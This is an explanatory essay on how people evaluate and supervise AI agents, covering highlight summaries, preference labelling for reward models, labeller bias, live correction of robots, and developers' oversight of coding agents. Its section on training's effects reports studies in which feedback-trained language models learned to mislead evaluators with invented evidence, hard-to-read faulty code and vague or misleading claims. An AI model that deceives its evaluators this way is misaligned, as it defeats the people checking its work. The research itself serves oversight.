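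Fast playback can hide hesitation. At four times normal speed, a two-second pause lasts half a second. Since pauses made a robot arm seem less competent in the experiments on motion timing, speeding up the footage would probably make a hesitant robot seem more competent. Fast playback is still a sensible way to show change over a long training period, as OpenAI did with a simulated robot that gathered about 70 hours of experience while learning to do a backflip.

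The sound played with a robot's movement can change where people see the movement end. In *Sonic Sleight of Hand* (Currie, Giannaccini and Bach, 2024), people watched a humanoid robot's hand reach forwards or pull back for less than half a second before it disappeared, then marked where they had last seen it. Motor noise accompanied each movement and stopped either 100 milliseconds before the movement ended or 100 milliseconds after. People placed the end of the same movement further along its path when the sound lasted longer. Sound also had an effect in later experiments, in which people compared the hand's last position with still images.

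The researchers chose a difference that people would not easily notice. Real robots also make mismatched sounds, as when a cooling fan keeps running after the arm has stopped, so a similar illusion could mislead someone judging whether a robot stopped short of a person or a vase. Currie and colleagues warn that such illusions can persist through repeated viewing unless people get specific feedback. The robot's measured stopping position would be safer evidence than an observer's impression.

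### How many runs, and who picked them

However good the display, a few clips reveal little about rare failures. If an agent fails in a fraction f of its runs, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n randomly chosen runs is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If an agent fails in 2% of runs, an observer who watches 20 runs has a 33% chance of seeing at least one failure. After 20 runs without a failure, the observer can rule out only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 2% takes 149 runs without a failure.

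These figures assume that each clip shows enough of a separate run for the observer to see any failure in it. If each clip instead covers a random tenth of a run, and a failure is visible in only one of those tenths, the chance of seeing a failure in 20 clips falls from 33% to about 4%. Twenty clips from the same run are even weaker evidence, because they may all reflect the same lucky start.

Hand-picked demonstrations make the calculation invalid. An agent that fails 70% of the time has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least 20 times in 100 runs. Someone who shows only those successes can make it look flawless. The clips prove that the agent can do the task, but give almost no information about how often it fails. If the presenter discloses that the clips came from 100 runs, the observer also knows that the agent succeeded in at least 20 of them.

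In *HIGHLIGHTS*, Amir and Amir (2018) mention that the scouting videos agencies make from an athlete's games have this problem, because they often include only successful moves. They wanted a short selection that did not leave out the failures.

### Picking the moments that matter

Random clips are the right evidence for how often an agent fails, but most of them may show nothing of interest, like a self-driving car stuck in traffic. Amir and Amir's program looks for situations in which the choice of action makes a large difference. It measures the importance of a situation s by

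I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

the gap between the agent's own estimates for its best and worst actions. The program then builds a summary in four steps:

1. It runs the agent through 50 games and calculates the importance of each situation.
2. It keeps the five most important situations so far, dropping the least important when a better one turns up.
3. It saves a clip of 40 steps around each, including ten that follow the important moment.
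4. It leaves a gap of 50 steps before considering another situation, so that clips do not overlap.

Amir and Amir tested the summaries on three versions of an agent that played Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which ghosts chase the player. The versions had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people watched pairs of summaries without seeing the scores and chose which agent should play for them. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with the highlights as with random clips, which is the difference between being right 60% and 78% of the time.

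The highlights had an even larger advantage over the agent's first five clips, with odds 12 times as high. First clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst. The best agent seemed to take more risks early on, and one viewer predicted that its "risky turns" would end its game sooner. People who watch only the start of a recording may be misled in the same way.

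The most important moments in a game can all look alike, so Amir and Amir made another version of the program that compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the summary and keeps the more important of the two. In a study with 48 people, this version helped most with the hardest comparison, between the agents trained for 200 and 400 games. Viewers often said they chose as they did because a ghost had caught the weaker agent in its summary. They were right about which agent was weaker, but a single capture in a selected clip is poor evidence of how often captures happen. Amir and Amir suggest telling viewers how likely each situation is.

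People could not know what a summary had left out, and their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first study, they were clearly more accurate with highlights than with random clips when comparing the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games, but they were no more confident.

### Knowing when to take over

In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) wanted people to learn which situations an agent could handle, so that they would take control only when necessary. A critical state is one in which a few actions are much better than the rest. The researchers identify these states by subtracting the average value of all actions from the value of the best one.

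The choice of formula affects what observers see. Suppose a cleaning robot beside the exit has one action worth 10 points and three worth nothing. Beside a vase, it has three safe actions worth 10 points each and a fourth, breaking the vase, worth −50.

| Situation | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the exit | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Beside the vase | 60 | 15 | 0 |

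A summary based on the measure in the last column, which other researchers have used, would leave out the vase. The measure in the first column has the opposite weakness, because almost every moment seems important when some terrible action is always available, as on a narrow bridge.

All three formulas rely on the agent's own estimates. If the robot has never learned that breaking a vase is bad, it will value all four actions beside the vase about equally. Every formula will give that situation a low importance score, so the summary would omit it even though the robot most needs watching there.

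Huang and colleagues hoped that people would notice when a critical state was missing. If a self-driving car's critical states include pedestrians only on crosswalks, for example, a passenger should be ready to brake for people crossing elsewhere. To test this, they showed 72 people information about a program playing Pong, a simple table-tennis game. Some saw a correct set of critical states, some saw a set with one flaw, and some learned only that the program won 95% of its games. A wrong action in a critical state clearly reduced trust, but a missing critical state did not. Almost half of the people who saw a correct set would still have taken over in a situation that the program could handle.

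In a second study, 60 people judged two simulated drivers trained for different lengths of time. Some saw what the drivers did in critical states. To choose these states, the researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each driver, kept the most critical 10%, sorted them into ten groups of similar states and picked the most critical from each group. Other participants saw one minute of ordinary driving or the driver's actions in random states. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more willing to take over from the worse driver than from the better one.

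But people who saw critical states were also less willing than the others to take over from either driver. Huang and colleagues count this as a gain in trust. That trust could be dangerous with the worse driver, which failed in some simple traffic situations. The number of failures people catch would be a better test than their willingness to leave the agent in control.

### Comparing agents and summarising many runs

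A summary that describes one agent well can still be of little help in choosing between two. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, point out that two capable agents may behave identically in the moments that both rate as most important, and differently everywhere else. Their program lets one agent play and checks at each step what the other would do. When the two disagree, it runs each separately for a few steps and compares where they end up. Two cars that overtake a lorry on different sides may soon be back in the same position, so the program gives that disagreement little weight. The agents then swap roles, because the one in control determines which situations arise.

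In a user study, people identified the better agent more often with these summaries than with separate highlights. However, the summaries leave out situations where the agents agree, even if both would break the vase.

Viewers of any kind of clip also have to work out the general pattern themselves. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) had a language model write a description of an agent from records of 50 runs. People preferred these descriptions to highlight clips, and were at least as good at matching them to the right agent as they were with clips. According to one description, an agent avoided obstacles well but sometimes took needlessly long routes when the obstacles were close together. A language model can also describe patterns that aren't there, so the researchers compared its descriptions with those of six experts and found no serious errors of this kind.

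For language-model agents, *Taxi* (2026) maps the steps of many runs at once. The maps show how much of its time an agent spends on each kind of behaviour, what it tends to do next, and how accurate the runs passing through each point are. On one set of tasks checking code for flaws, Gemini 2.5 Pro often went from recovering from one error to recovering from another. A map like this shows how common a habit is, which five clips cannot. But someone has to decide which behaviours to distinguish, and if careful reading and skimming share a category, the map cannot show the difference.

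## Having people compare two runs

Once the clips are ready, a developer needs answers that a training program can use. Ratings are hard to compare across people, because one person's 3 out of 5 may be another person's 4. Many developers instead use preference comparisons, in which observers, usually called labellers, choose between two runs. Each choice carries little information, but labellers choose quickly, and a program can turn a thousand choices into a reward for training.

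### From choices to a reward

The program that does this is a reward model, which takes a run and produces a score, R. Developers usually link scores to choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

A run's chance of winning a comparison depends only on the gap between the two scores. Runs with equal scores each win half the time. A run that is one unit ahead wins 73% of the time, and one that is three units ahead wins 95% of the time.

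The scores start out arbitrary. For each pair, the computer works out the probability that the formula gives to the run the person chose. It then adjusts the model to lower

loss = −Σ log P(chosen run beats the other).

If a person chose A and the formula gave A a 73% chance of being chosen, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the formula gave A only a 27% chance, the pair adds 1.31, and the adjustment raises A's score relative to B's. The fitted model then replaces a hand-written reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to score highly. Developers often collect new comparisons of the retrained agent's runs and repeat the process.

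In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected comparisons of simulated robot hands in four rounds. In each round, five labellers made 1,000 comparisons, taking 10 to 20 seconds for each. The researchers cut every run into overlapping pieces of about a third of a second and gave each piece the label of the whole run. This produced between 100,000 and 200,000 training examples from the same 1,000 human judgements. A finger movement that nobody noticed could therefore gain or lose reward because of something elsewhere in the run.

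### A shared bias does not average out

Suppose run A is worse than run B by 1 unit because the cleaning robot left some dirt behind. A also looks smoother, and fluency bias adds 1.5 units to the observer's rating of it. The observer therefore rates A 0.5 units above B and picks it with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62.

Collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to favour the wrong run. A single label is wrong 62% of the time, the majority of 11 labels is wrong 80% of the time, and the majority of 101 labels is wrong more than 99% of the time. As labels accumulate, the reward model's estimate converges on A being better by half a unit.

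Random mistakes have a different effect from bias. Suppose that unbiased but bored labellers click at random 40% of the time. They choose B, the better run, 73% of the time when they pay attention and 50% of the time when they don't, or 64% overall. The fitted gap shrinks from 1 unit to about 0.57, but the majority of 101 labels still favours B more than 99% of the time.

A developer can't tell from the labels alone which of these situations they are in, because unbiased observers would also choose A 62% of the time if it really were better by half a unit. Agreement among labellers doesn't rule out bias either, since they may all like smooth movement. The developer needs a separate measure of at least some runs, such as how much dirt was left.

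A bias of this size does the most harm when the runs are close in quality. If A were worse by 3 units, labellers would still prefer B 82% of the time. So they will mostly get the order right early in training, when some runs are terrible, but are more likely to get it wrong later, when the agent is fairly good and its runs differ mainly in style.

### What labellers find difficult

In *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024), 12 people compared 36 pairs of videos in which a simulated robot arm moved a can from a table to a bin. Afterwards, they watched recordings of their screens and explained their choices. All of them put safety or efficiency first, but they struggled to turn this into a rule. One person first considered knocking the can over serious, because the robot would probably fail to grab it, but changed their priorities after seeing the robot push a can over and pick it up anyway.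 A reward model fitted to that person's choices would be trained on two different standards.

Others couldn't say whether a path was long, because they didn't know how long the paths usually were. One person missed a small collision between the can and the table. Some things people cared about, such as the force of a contact, were not visible. Labelling took only 15 minutes per session on average, but one participant called it "incredibly tedious".

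The researchers then built a labelling tool, also named FARPLS, to deal with these problems. It begins with pairs that differ a lot, so people see the range of behaviour before making fine distinctions. Buttons jump to moments such as a collision or the highest point of the can, and charts show where a run is unusual. The tool occasionally repeats an earlier pair, praises labellers who give the same answer, and suggests a break to those who don't.

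In a trial with 42 people, half used the tool and half saw plain videos side by side. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. People with the tool gave the same answer to a repeated pair 89% of the time, compared with 79% for those with plain videos. They also found it easier to settle on criteria and were less bored, but they took about 31 minutes instead of 22.

Consistency is a limited measure, because a labeller who always picks the smoother run will be perfectly consistent. The tool's users may also have taken more care because it kept giving them feedback on their consistency. Lyu and colleagues did not train a robot on either set of labels, so the trial can't show which set would have produced the better robot.

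The labellers were poor judges of what they had missed. The two groups were about equally confident, and both gave a neutral answer when asked whether they might have overlooked details. Yet interviews revealed that of the 21 people with plain videos, 18 had ignored power use, 14 contact force and 8 the angle of the can. They could hardly have judged power or force from a video, but they could see the angle of the can.

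Ding and colleagues asked labellers a vaguer question, which of two robot hands moved more like a human hand, and told them to pick one only if they saw a clear difference. After the last round, labellers preferred the retrained hands to the originals 36% of the time, preferred the originals 13% of the time, and answered "Not Sure" the other 51%. Leaving out the unsure answers would give the retrained hands a win rate of 73%, but would hide that labellers saw no clear difference in about half of the pairs.

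The five labellers mostly agreed, but they sometimes differed about which versions of a hand looked more human. Some of this disagreement may be chance, because each person saw a different random selection of runs. The same five people supplied the training labels and judged the final hands, so the result shows only that the hands came to suit them. Other people may have different ideas of humanlike movement.

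### Good outcomes or good decisions

Even a careful choice between two clips can mean different things. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher return, counting only the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far each clip departs from good decisions. They measure this departure by regret:

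regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)].

These are the V and Q of the advantage formula for the best possible policy, so regret is the sum of the expected return lost through each action. An optimal action adds nothing.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step and starts five tiles from the exit. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the return account predicts that people will split evenly. But the first clip has no regret. At the end of the second, the robot has lost two points and is seven tiles from the exit, so the best total it can still achieve is −9 instead of −5, a regret of 4. With regret in place of return, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

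In an example from Knox and colleagues, one car speeds towards a wall but the clip stops before impact, while another car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Under the return account, the first clip is better because nothing bad has happened yet. Luck can also make the two accounts differ, since a winning lottery ticket brings a high return even if buying it was a bad decision. Regret differs from the policy-dependent feedback people gave the virtual dogs, because regret compares an action with the best one available rather than with the learner's usual behaviour.

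To test the two accounts, the researchers taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid, where reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task or preferred to hit the sheep left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the return and regret of each clip. Regret predicted people's choices better than return did, but left much unexplained. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for return and 0.57 for regret, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the answer people gave.

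The return account also has a mathematical weakness. If two clips are equally long, adding two points to every step raises both returns equally, so the predicted choice stays the same. The same comparisons therefore fit a reward of −1 per step, which makes a robot hurry to the exit, and a reward of +1 per step, which makes it avoid the exit for ever. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret would identify a reward whose optimal behaviour is correct.

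The main objection to regret is that it assumes labellers can recognise a good decision. A novice watching two chess programs can see who won, but often can't tell whether a sacrifice was a good move. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes an account that depends less on expertise, in which people judge a clip by adding the rewards in it to the value they place on the situation where it ends. That value can reflect a mistaken belief, so someone who wrongly thinks the speeding car can still brake may prefer that clip without wanting a crash.

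If people judge decisions while the algorithm assumes they are judging returns, it will treat a measure of how good each decision was as the reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this error.

Later tests suggest that the answer depends partly on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to steer people towards judging by return or by regret in a similar delivery task. Showing people each clip's return or regret shifted their choices towards the number they saw. Training people to calculate return or regret also worked, though regret training had no measurable effect on their choices in a new game, perhaps because the training tired them out.

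Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Compared with "Which path do you prefer?", the question "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices towards return. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them slightly towards regret, but with nine people per question, that shift could be due to chance. There was also less room to move in that direction, because the choices of people who got no special instructions were already closer to regret.

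Training labellers may not solve the problem. People trained to judge by return followed the rule closely, but the reward model fitted to their choices led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward under the return account. Labels that match the algorithm's assumption are of little use if many different rewards fit them. A developer who wants to know about decisions should ask about decisions and fit a formula based on regret. Asking separately about outcomes can add information, as in the lottery ticket example.

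### What training does to observers' mistakes

A labeller's mistake at first affects only the choice between two existing runs. Training then produces new runs and favours whatever raises the score. Suppose that with the same amount of practice, the cleaning robot can learn either to leave less dirt, which adds 1 unit to its score, or to move more smoothly, which adds 1.5 units. Training will favour smoothness as long as it adds more to the score.

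The reward model may have looked accurate before the robot was trained on it. If the robots that moved more smoothly in the original clips also tended to clean better, a model that rewarded smoothness would have ranked most of those clips correctly. Training can then produce a robot that moves very smoothly but leaves dirt everywhere. New comparisons will correct the reward model if labellers notice the dirt, but not if they share the bias that caused the problem. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a similar process in language models, where a bias in people's preferences can make a model agree with its users more.

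When Ding and colleagues trained robot hands mainly to maximise the learned reward, the reward rose but the hands performed their tasks badly. The reward model received the positions of the finger joints and the commands sent to them, but nothing about the object, so it could score how a hand moved but not whether it caught the ball. The researchers got better results by adding a small amount of the learned reward to each task's own reward, but the average success rate on the 17 training tasks still fell from 55% to 47%. The labellers made no mistake, since they were asked about humanlike movement, but their preferences should not be treated as a measure of competence.

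Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can raise people's approval without making answers more correct. They used two small language models, one that chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another that wrote short programs.

The researchers trained the first model in two ways, once with a reward model that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and once with one that came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models. For programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They did not know whether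 the output came from before or after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

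Correctness barely improved in any of the three. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance. They still used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazy. The trained model's wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs were harder to read but often passed every test the students wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the answers improved and wrong ones misled people far less often.

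Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major bugs in the code, including one that cut inputs short. A system without the whole passage often can't learn which answer is right, but it can still learn to sound convincing. When the researchers corrected one of the experiments and also switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy above 70%, and the gap between reward and correctness disappeared.

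The evaluators approved more wrong answers, so the experiment still shows that people can become worse at judging a model after it is trained. But it is poor evidence that ordinary training would have this effect. Chandna and colleagues reran only one setting, and the programming result has its own limitation, because a reward for passing two easy tests leaves out most of what makes a program correct. They do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

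*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a separate experiment. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80% of its responses received the top rating, 48% more than before. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, unverified claims, vague wording and true but misleading statements. Judged by its ratings alone, the model would have seemed simply more helpful.

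### Blinded trials of robots

Researchers also use comparisons to rank trained robots. *RoboArena* (2025) describes a network in which evaluators choose their own tasks and surroundings, try two policies on a real robot and say which did better. The trials are double-blind, so the evaluators do not know which policy is which. Researchers can use the Bradley-Terry formula to combine such choices into a score for each policy rather than each run.

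Hiding which policy is which guards against favouritism. An evaluator who knows that a policy comes from their own laboratory may see its pauses as careful and a rival's as confused, or may choose a task that suits their laboratory's policy. Comparing two policies on the same task prevents one from looking better because its task was easier. Because the tasks vary, developers gain less from tuning a robot to one test.

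Evaluators at seven academic institutions made 612 comparisons of seven policies for *RoboArena*. The resulting ranking was closer to one based on exhaustive testing than rankings from conventional single-site tests were. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair about 29 comparisons. A policy that would win 62% of the time in the long run still has about a 9% chance of losing most of its 29 comparisons. Combining results across pairs reduces this problem, and the newer *RoboColosseum* (2026) can direct more trials to pairs whose order is uncertain. *RoboColosseum* also points out that *RoboArena* used only one type of robot, and that letting evaluators choose everything makes it hard to test the effect of any single factor.

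Evaluators who don't know which policy is controlling a robot can still be influenced by how the robot moves. They can prefer an arm that moves smoothly but drops the cup to a jerky one that delivers it. If evaluators also record whether each attempt succeeded, researchers can look for trials in which the preferred robot failed and the other succeeded, and ask the evaluators why they preferred the one that failed.

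## Supervising an agent while it acts

A labeller can replay two clips before choosing between them, but someone supervising an agent live sees only one unfinished run. They have to predict where the agent is heading, decide whether it will fail, and step in while that can still help. A person watching the cleaning robot roll towards a vase learns more with every tile it crosses, but has less time to stop it.

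A correct prediction helps a supervisor only if they can act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists other requirements, including permission to act, the skill to do so and a correct understanding of the situation. The benefits of intervening must also outweigh the downsides, since a wrong intervention can do harm, and so can failing to intervene. A primer listed by the Social Science Research Council, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, stresses that users must be able to act before small divergences turn into serious failures.

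### Treating silence as approval

Some robots learn from live supervision. When a person pushes a robot's arm towards a different spot, the learning program treats the push as evidence that the arm was going wrong. Some programs also treat the absence of a push as approval. COACH instead ignores periods without feedback.

The absence of a correction reliably indicates approval only if people correct the robot whenever it is about to fail and otherwise leave it alone. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people. Each stood beside a robot arm while it placed coloured shapes into holes of the same colour 64 times, and could push the arm whenever they wanted. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often.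 In fact, the robot followed preset paths, and everyone received the full payment.

Half of the participants supervised a weak robot, which would have succeeded in 25% of its placements without help, and the other half supervised a strong one, which would have succeeded in 75%. In half of the failures the arm was heading for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it would have missed the holes. Each participant saw one of three kinds of motion: direct, legible, or illegible. Illegible motion hid the goal by first heading somewhere else.

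The published results were the opposite of what Wang and colleagues expected. They expected people to trust the strong robot, and therefore to correct it later and miss more of its failures. They also expected people to distrust the weak robot and correct it when it didn't need correcting.

| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected needlessly | 2.0% | 9.8% |
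| Average time before a correction (legible motion) | 14.8 s | 13.6 s |
| Share of the path still to travel at that point (legible motion) | 4% | 16% |

People also corrected the strong robot earlier when the motion was direct. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected a lot from the strong robot and stepped in at the first sign that it might fall short, but gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt until it was clearly about to fail. Someone who waits until only 4% of the path is left will sometimes wait too long, which could explain the extra misses. People missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, which is evidence against tiredness as the cause, even though the weak robot needed 48 corrections from each person and the strong one only 16.

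Legible motion did not measurably improve people's accuracy or make them step in sooner. Perhaps most people waited until the arm was nearly at its destination, when any kind of motion makes the goal obvious. The study could also have missed a modest benefit, because only ten people saw each combination of robot and motion. The tests on timing treated every correction as independent, but corrections by the same person tend to be alike, so the tests probably overstate how certain the differences in timing are.

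### What an uncorrected run is worth

A program that learns from silence needs to know how many uncorrected runs were in fact heading for failure. Let f be the share of all runs heading for failure, m the share of those that people miss, and u the share of good runs that they correct needlessly. Then

P(heading for failure | no correction) = f × m / [f × m + (1 − f) × (1 − u)].

With the averages in the table, this is about 26% for the weak robot and 1% for the strong one. A program that treated silence as approval would therefore count a bad placement as good in about a quarter of the weak robot's uncorrected runs.

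Part of this difference comes from the robots themselves. If people missed 5% of failures with both robots and never made a needless correction, 13% of the weak robot's uncorrected runs would still be heading for failure, compared with less than 2% of the strong robot's.

The 26% and 1% come from arithmetic on the published averages, but Wang and colleagues report that 4.1% of uncorrected placements were heading for failure with the weak robot and 7.1% with the strong one. They therefore advise researchers to rely less on silence when the robot is strong. Averaging each person's percentage, instead of pooling everyone's runs, cannot explain why the two sets of figures differ, because if people missed 11.3% of the weak robot's failures, that average would have to be at least 8%.

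The numbers would be consistent if the labels for the two robots were swapped in this part of the results. Missing 11.3% of the strong robot's failures would give a figure of about 4%, and missing 2.8% of the weak robot's failures would give about 8%. The correction counts also suggest a swap. The published rates imply about 1,290 corrections of the weak robot, but exchanging the two missed-correction rates gives about 1,410, which nearly matches the 1,411 listed in the paper's appendix.

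Only the raw data can show whether the labels were swapped. If they were, people missed more of the strong robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted, but still corrected it earlier when they did step in. Whichever robot the 11.3% belongs to, an uncorrected run is weaker evidence of success when the robot is weak.

### Complacency and overtrust

The researchers' original prediction had a long history. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its performance justifies, and complacency means monitoring it less closely because it has been reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) trace research on both to Lisanne Bainbridge's "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while depriving them of the practice they would need to step in. Later studies found that reliable automation can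 make people monitor less, and that high levels of automation can leave them "out of the loop", less able to understand what the system is doing.

Mitchell and colleagues write that people who supervise AI agents but seldom have to intervene lose situation awareness, which means noticing and understanding what matters around them. Yet they must stay alert enough to engage deeply at the few moments when the agent needs them.

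In the robot experiment, people missed fewer failures with the more reliable robot, which seems to contradict this literature. But even that robot was heading for failure in one placement out of four, so its supervisor had to act every minute or two. An agent that fails once in 100 runs gives its supervisor long stretches with nothing to do. People may well become complacent only with an agent much more reliable than either robot in the experiment.

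Other features of the task would have kept people alert. They had nothing else to do, expected to earn more by paying attention, and could correct the robot with a push. Most failures were also easy to recognise once the arm got close, since the shape was about to go into a hole of the wrong colour or into no hole at all. A better test of complacency would use a robot that almost always succeeds and give its supervisors other work to do.

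People who use AI at work describe conditions much closer to that. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users. One described becoming "mindless" once the system was clearly doing a good job, and another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that did not exist. In the researchers' later experiment, 36 people readily identified faulty code when it visibly failed its checks. They often missed silent defects, which cause no visible failure, but remained confident. A red square heading for a blue hole is a visible error, so it is more like a failed check than a silent defect.

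### Stepping in or waiting

A supervisor may see a mistake that the agent is about to correct. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies how often this happens with language-model agents that browse the web, edit documents and work across several applications. Its dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 traces (records of an agent's steps) with 1,403 marked errors. Two language models proposed the annotations, and three researchers checked every one.

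In one trace, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's website three steps after that. A supervisor who stepped in immediately would have saved it only a few steps.

The agents recovered from 725 of the errors without help. The recovery rate was 55% in a set of desktop and browser tasks and 33% in a set of web tasks. The median recovery took two steps in the first set and three in the second, but the longest took 78. When an agent showed that it had recognised an error, it usually did so about one step after making it. In 172 cases, the agent resolved the error without showing that it had recognised it, so a supervisor can't assume that an agent will fail to fix a mistake it hasn't acknowledged.

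These figures suggest waiting a few steps for the agent to recover, but not many. In the desktop and browser tasks, an agent that has just made an error has a 55% chance of recovering. At least half of the recoveries happen within two steps, so an agent that hasn't recovered by then has at most a 38% chance of doing so. In the web tasks, the chance falls from 33% to about 20% after three steps without recovery.

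How long to wait also depends on what could go wrong in the meantime. Let r be the chance that the agent will recover, D the extra damage from waiting if it does not, and C the cost of interrupting it. If an intervention would fix the problem and a recovery would leave no lasting harm, stepping in at once is better when

(1 − r) × D > C.

With r at 0.55, an interruption is justified only if D is more than about 2.2 times C. Text in the wrong field will rarely meet that condition. An agent about to delete the only copy of a folder justifies an interruption even if it usually corrects its mistakes, because it can't undo this one.

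A supervisor should not be much reassured when an agent recovers from only some of its errors. Agents completed the task in 18% of such runs, compared with 21% of runs in which they recovered from no errors and 60% of runs in which they recovered from all of them. These differences don't show that recovery caused the success, since easier tasks probably make both more likely.

Duan and colleagues also built a program that uses up to five recent steps to predict whether an agent will recover from an error. It was right about 74 to 77% of the time, depending on the model running the agent, and it identified 59 to 75% of the errors that persisted. They did not test whether intervening based on its predictions would have helped. Recovery rates are changing as models improve. On the desktop and browser tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 from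 66%, and more recent models may well do better.

A needless interruption can do very little harm. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), language models, instead of people, supervised other agents live. When they intervened in runs that would have succeeded anyway, the results changed by less than one point on average, mostly because the agent went on to complete its task. The supervisors raised false alarms in 18% of the cases where they watched one agent succeed and in 8% of those where they watched a weaker agent succeed. This resembles the needless corrections of the strong robot, but the study did not match the agents' numbers of successes and failures.

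Experience may affect how long people are willing to wait before intervening. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot finding its way past walls and dead ends, then explained why they had stepped in. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping. Experienced operators gave it more time, and one of them thought the robot would probably have returned to the most efficient task if they had been more patient. A robot that drove in the wrong direction without stopping would give novices no such sign.

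### How closely people watch

All of this assumes that someone is watching the agent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025 and found that they rarely monitored their coding agents in real time. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, so the pattern may be less common elsewhere.

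The researchers think developers skipped live monitoring partly because they had divided the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly and that they could check afterwards. This is reasonable if mistakes are easy to find and undo. When developers did notice trouble during a run, they often did so through a rough cue, such as the agent taking unusually long. By then the agent may be well past the first few steps, where most recoveries happen.

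Stepping in did not always work either. One developer gave an agent the right information partway through a task, but it did not get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again, losing all the work done so far.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, found more live intervention. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they oversee agents. In the survey, 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent when necessary, and 40% said they let it run with little monitoring. Respondents could choose both answers, and someone can interrupt an agent without watching it continuously. Consistent with the research on complacency, 32% said they paid less attention after an agent had performed reliably several times. Both studies relied on self-reports, and people may not notice when their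 attention drifts.

People can watch an agent closely and still not understand what it is doing. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026) asked 14 people to design and try out an agent that used a coffee chain's website. One participant could not tell whether the agent was still thinking, had already chosen something or was waiting for the page to load. Another, who had set the agent to display only the names of its actions, watched it open one menu category after another to look for items with oat milk. This participant could not work out the agent's strategy, so they could not judge whether it was working properly.

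Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. The user then has to answer explicitly, but the answer may not be much more informative than silence. Salerno and colleagues asked 107 people about permission requests, and found that 34% had become less careful with them over time and 21% approved them by default. They also cite a report that users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may come from tiredness or a deadline. A permission system that learned from these approvals would have the same flaw as a robot that learns from silence.

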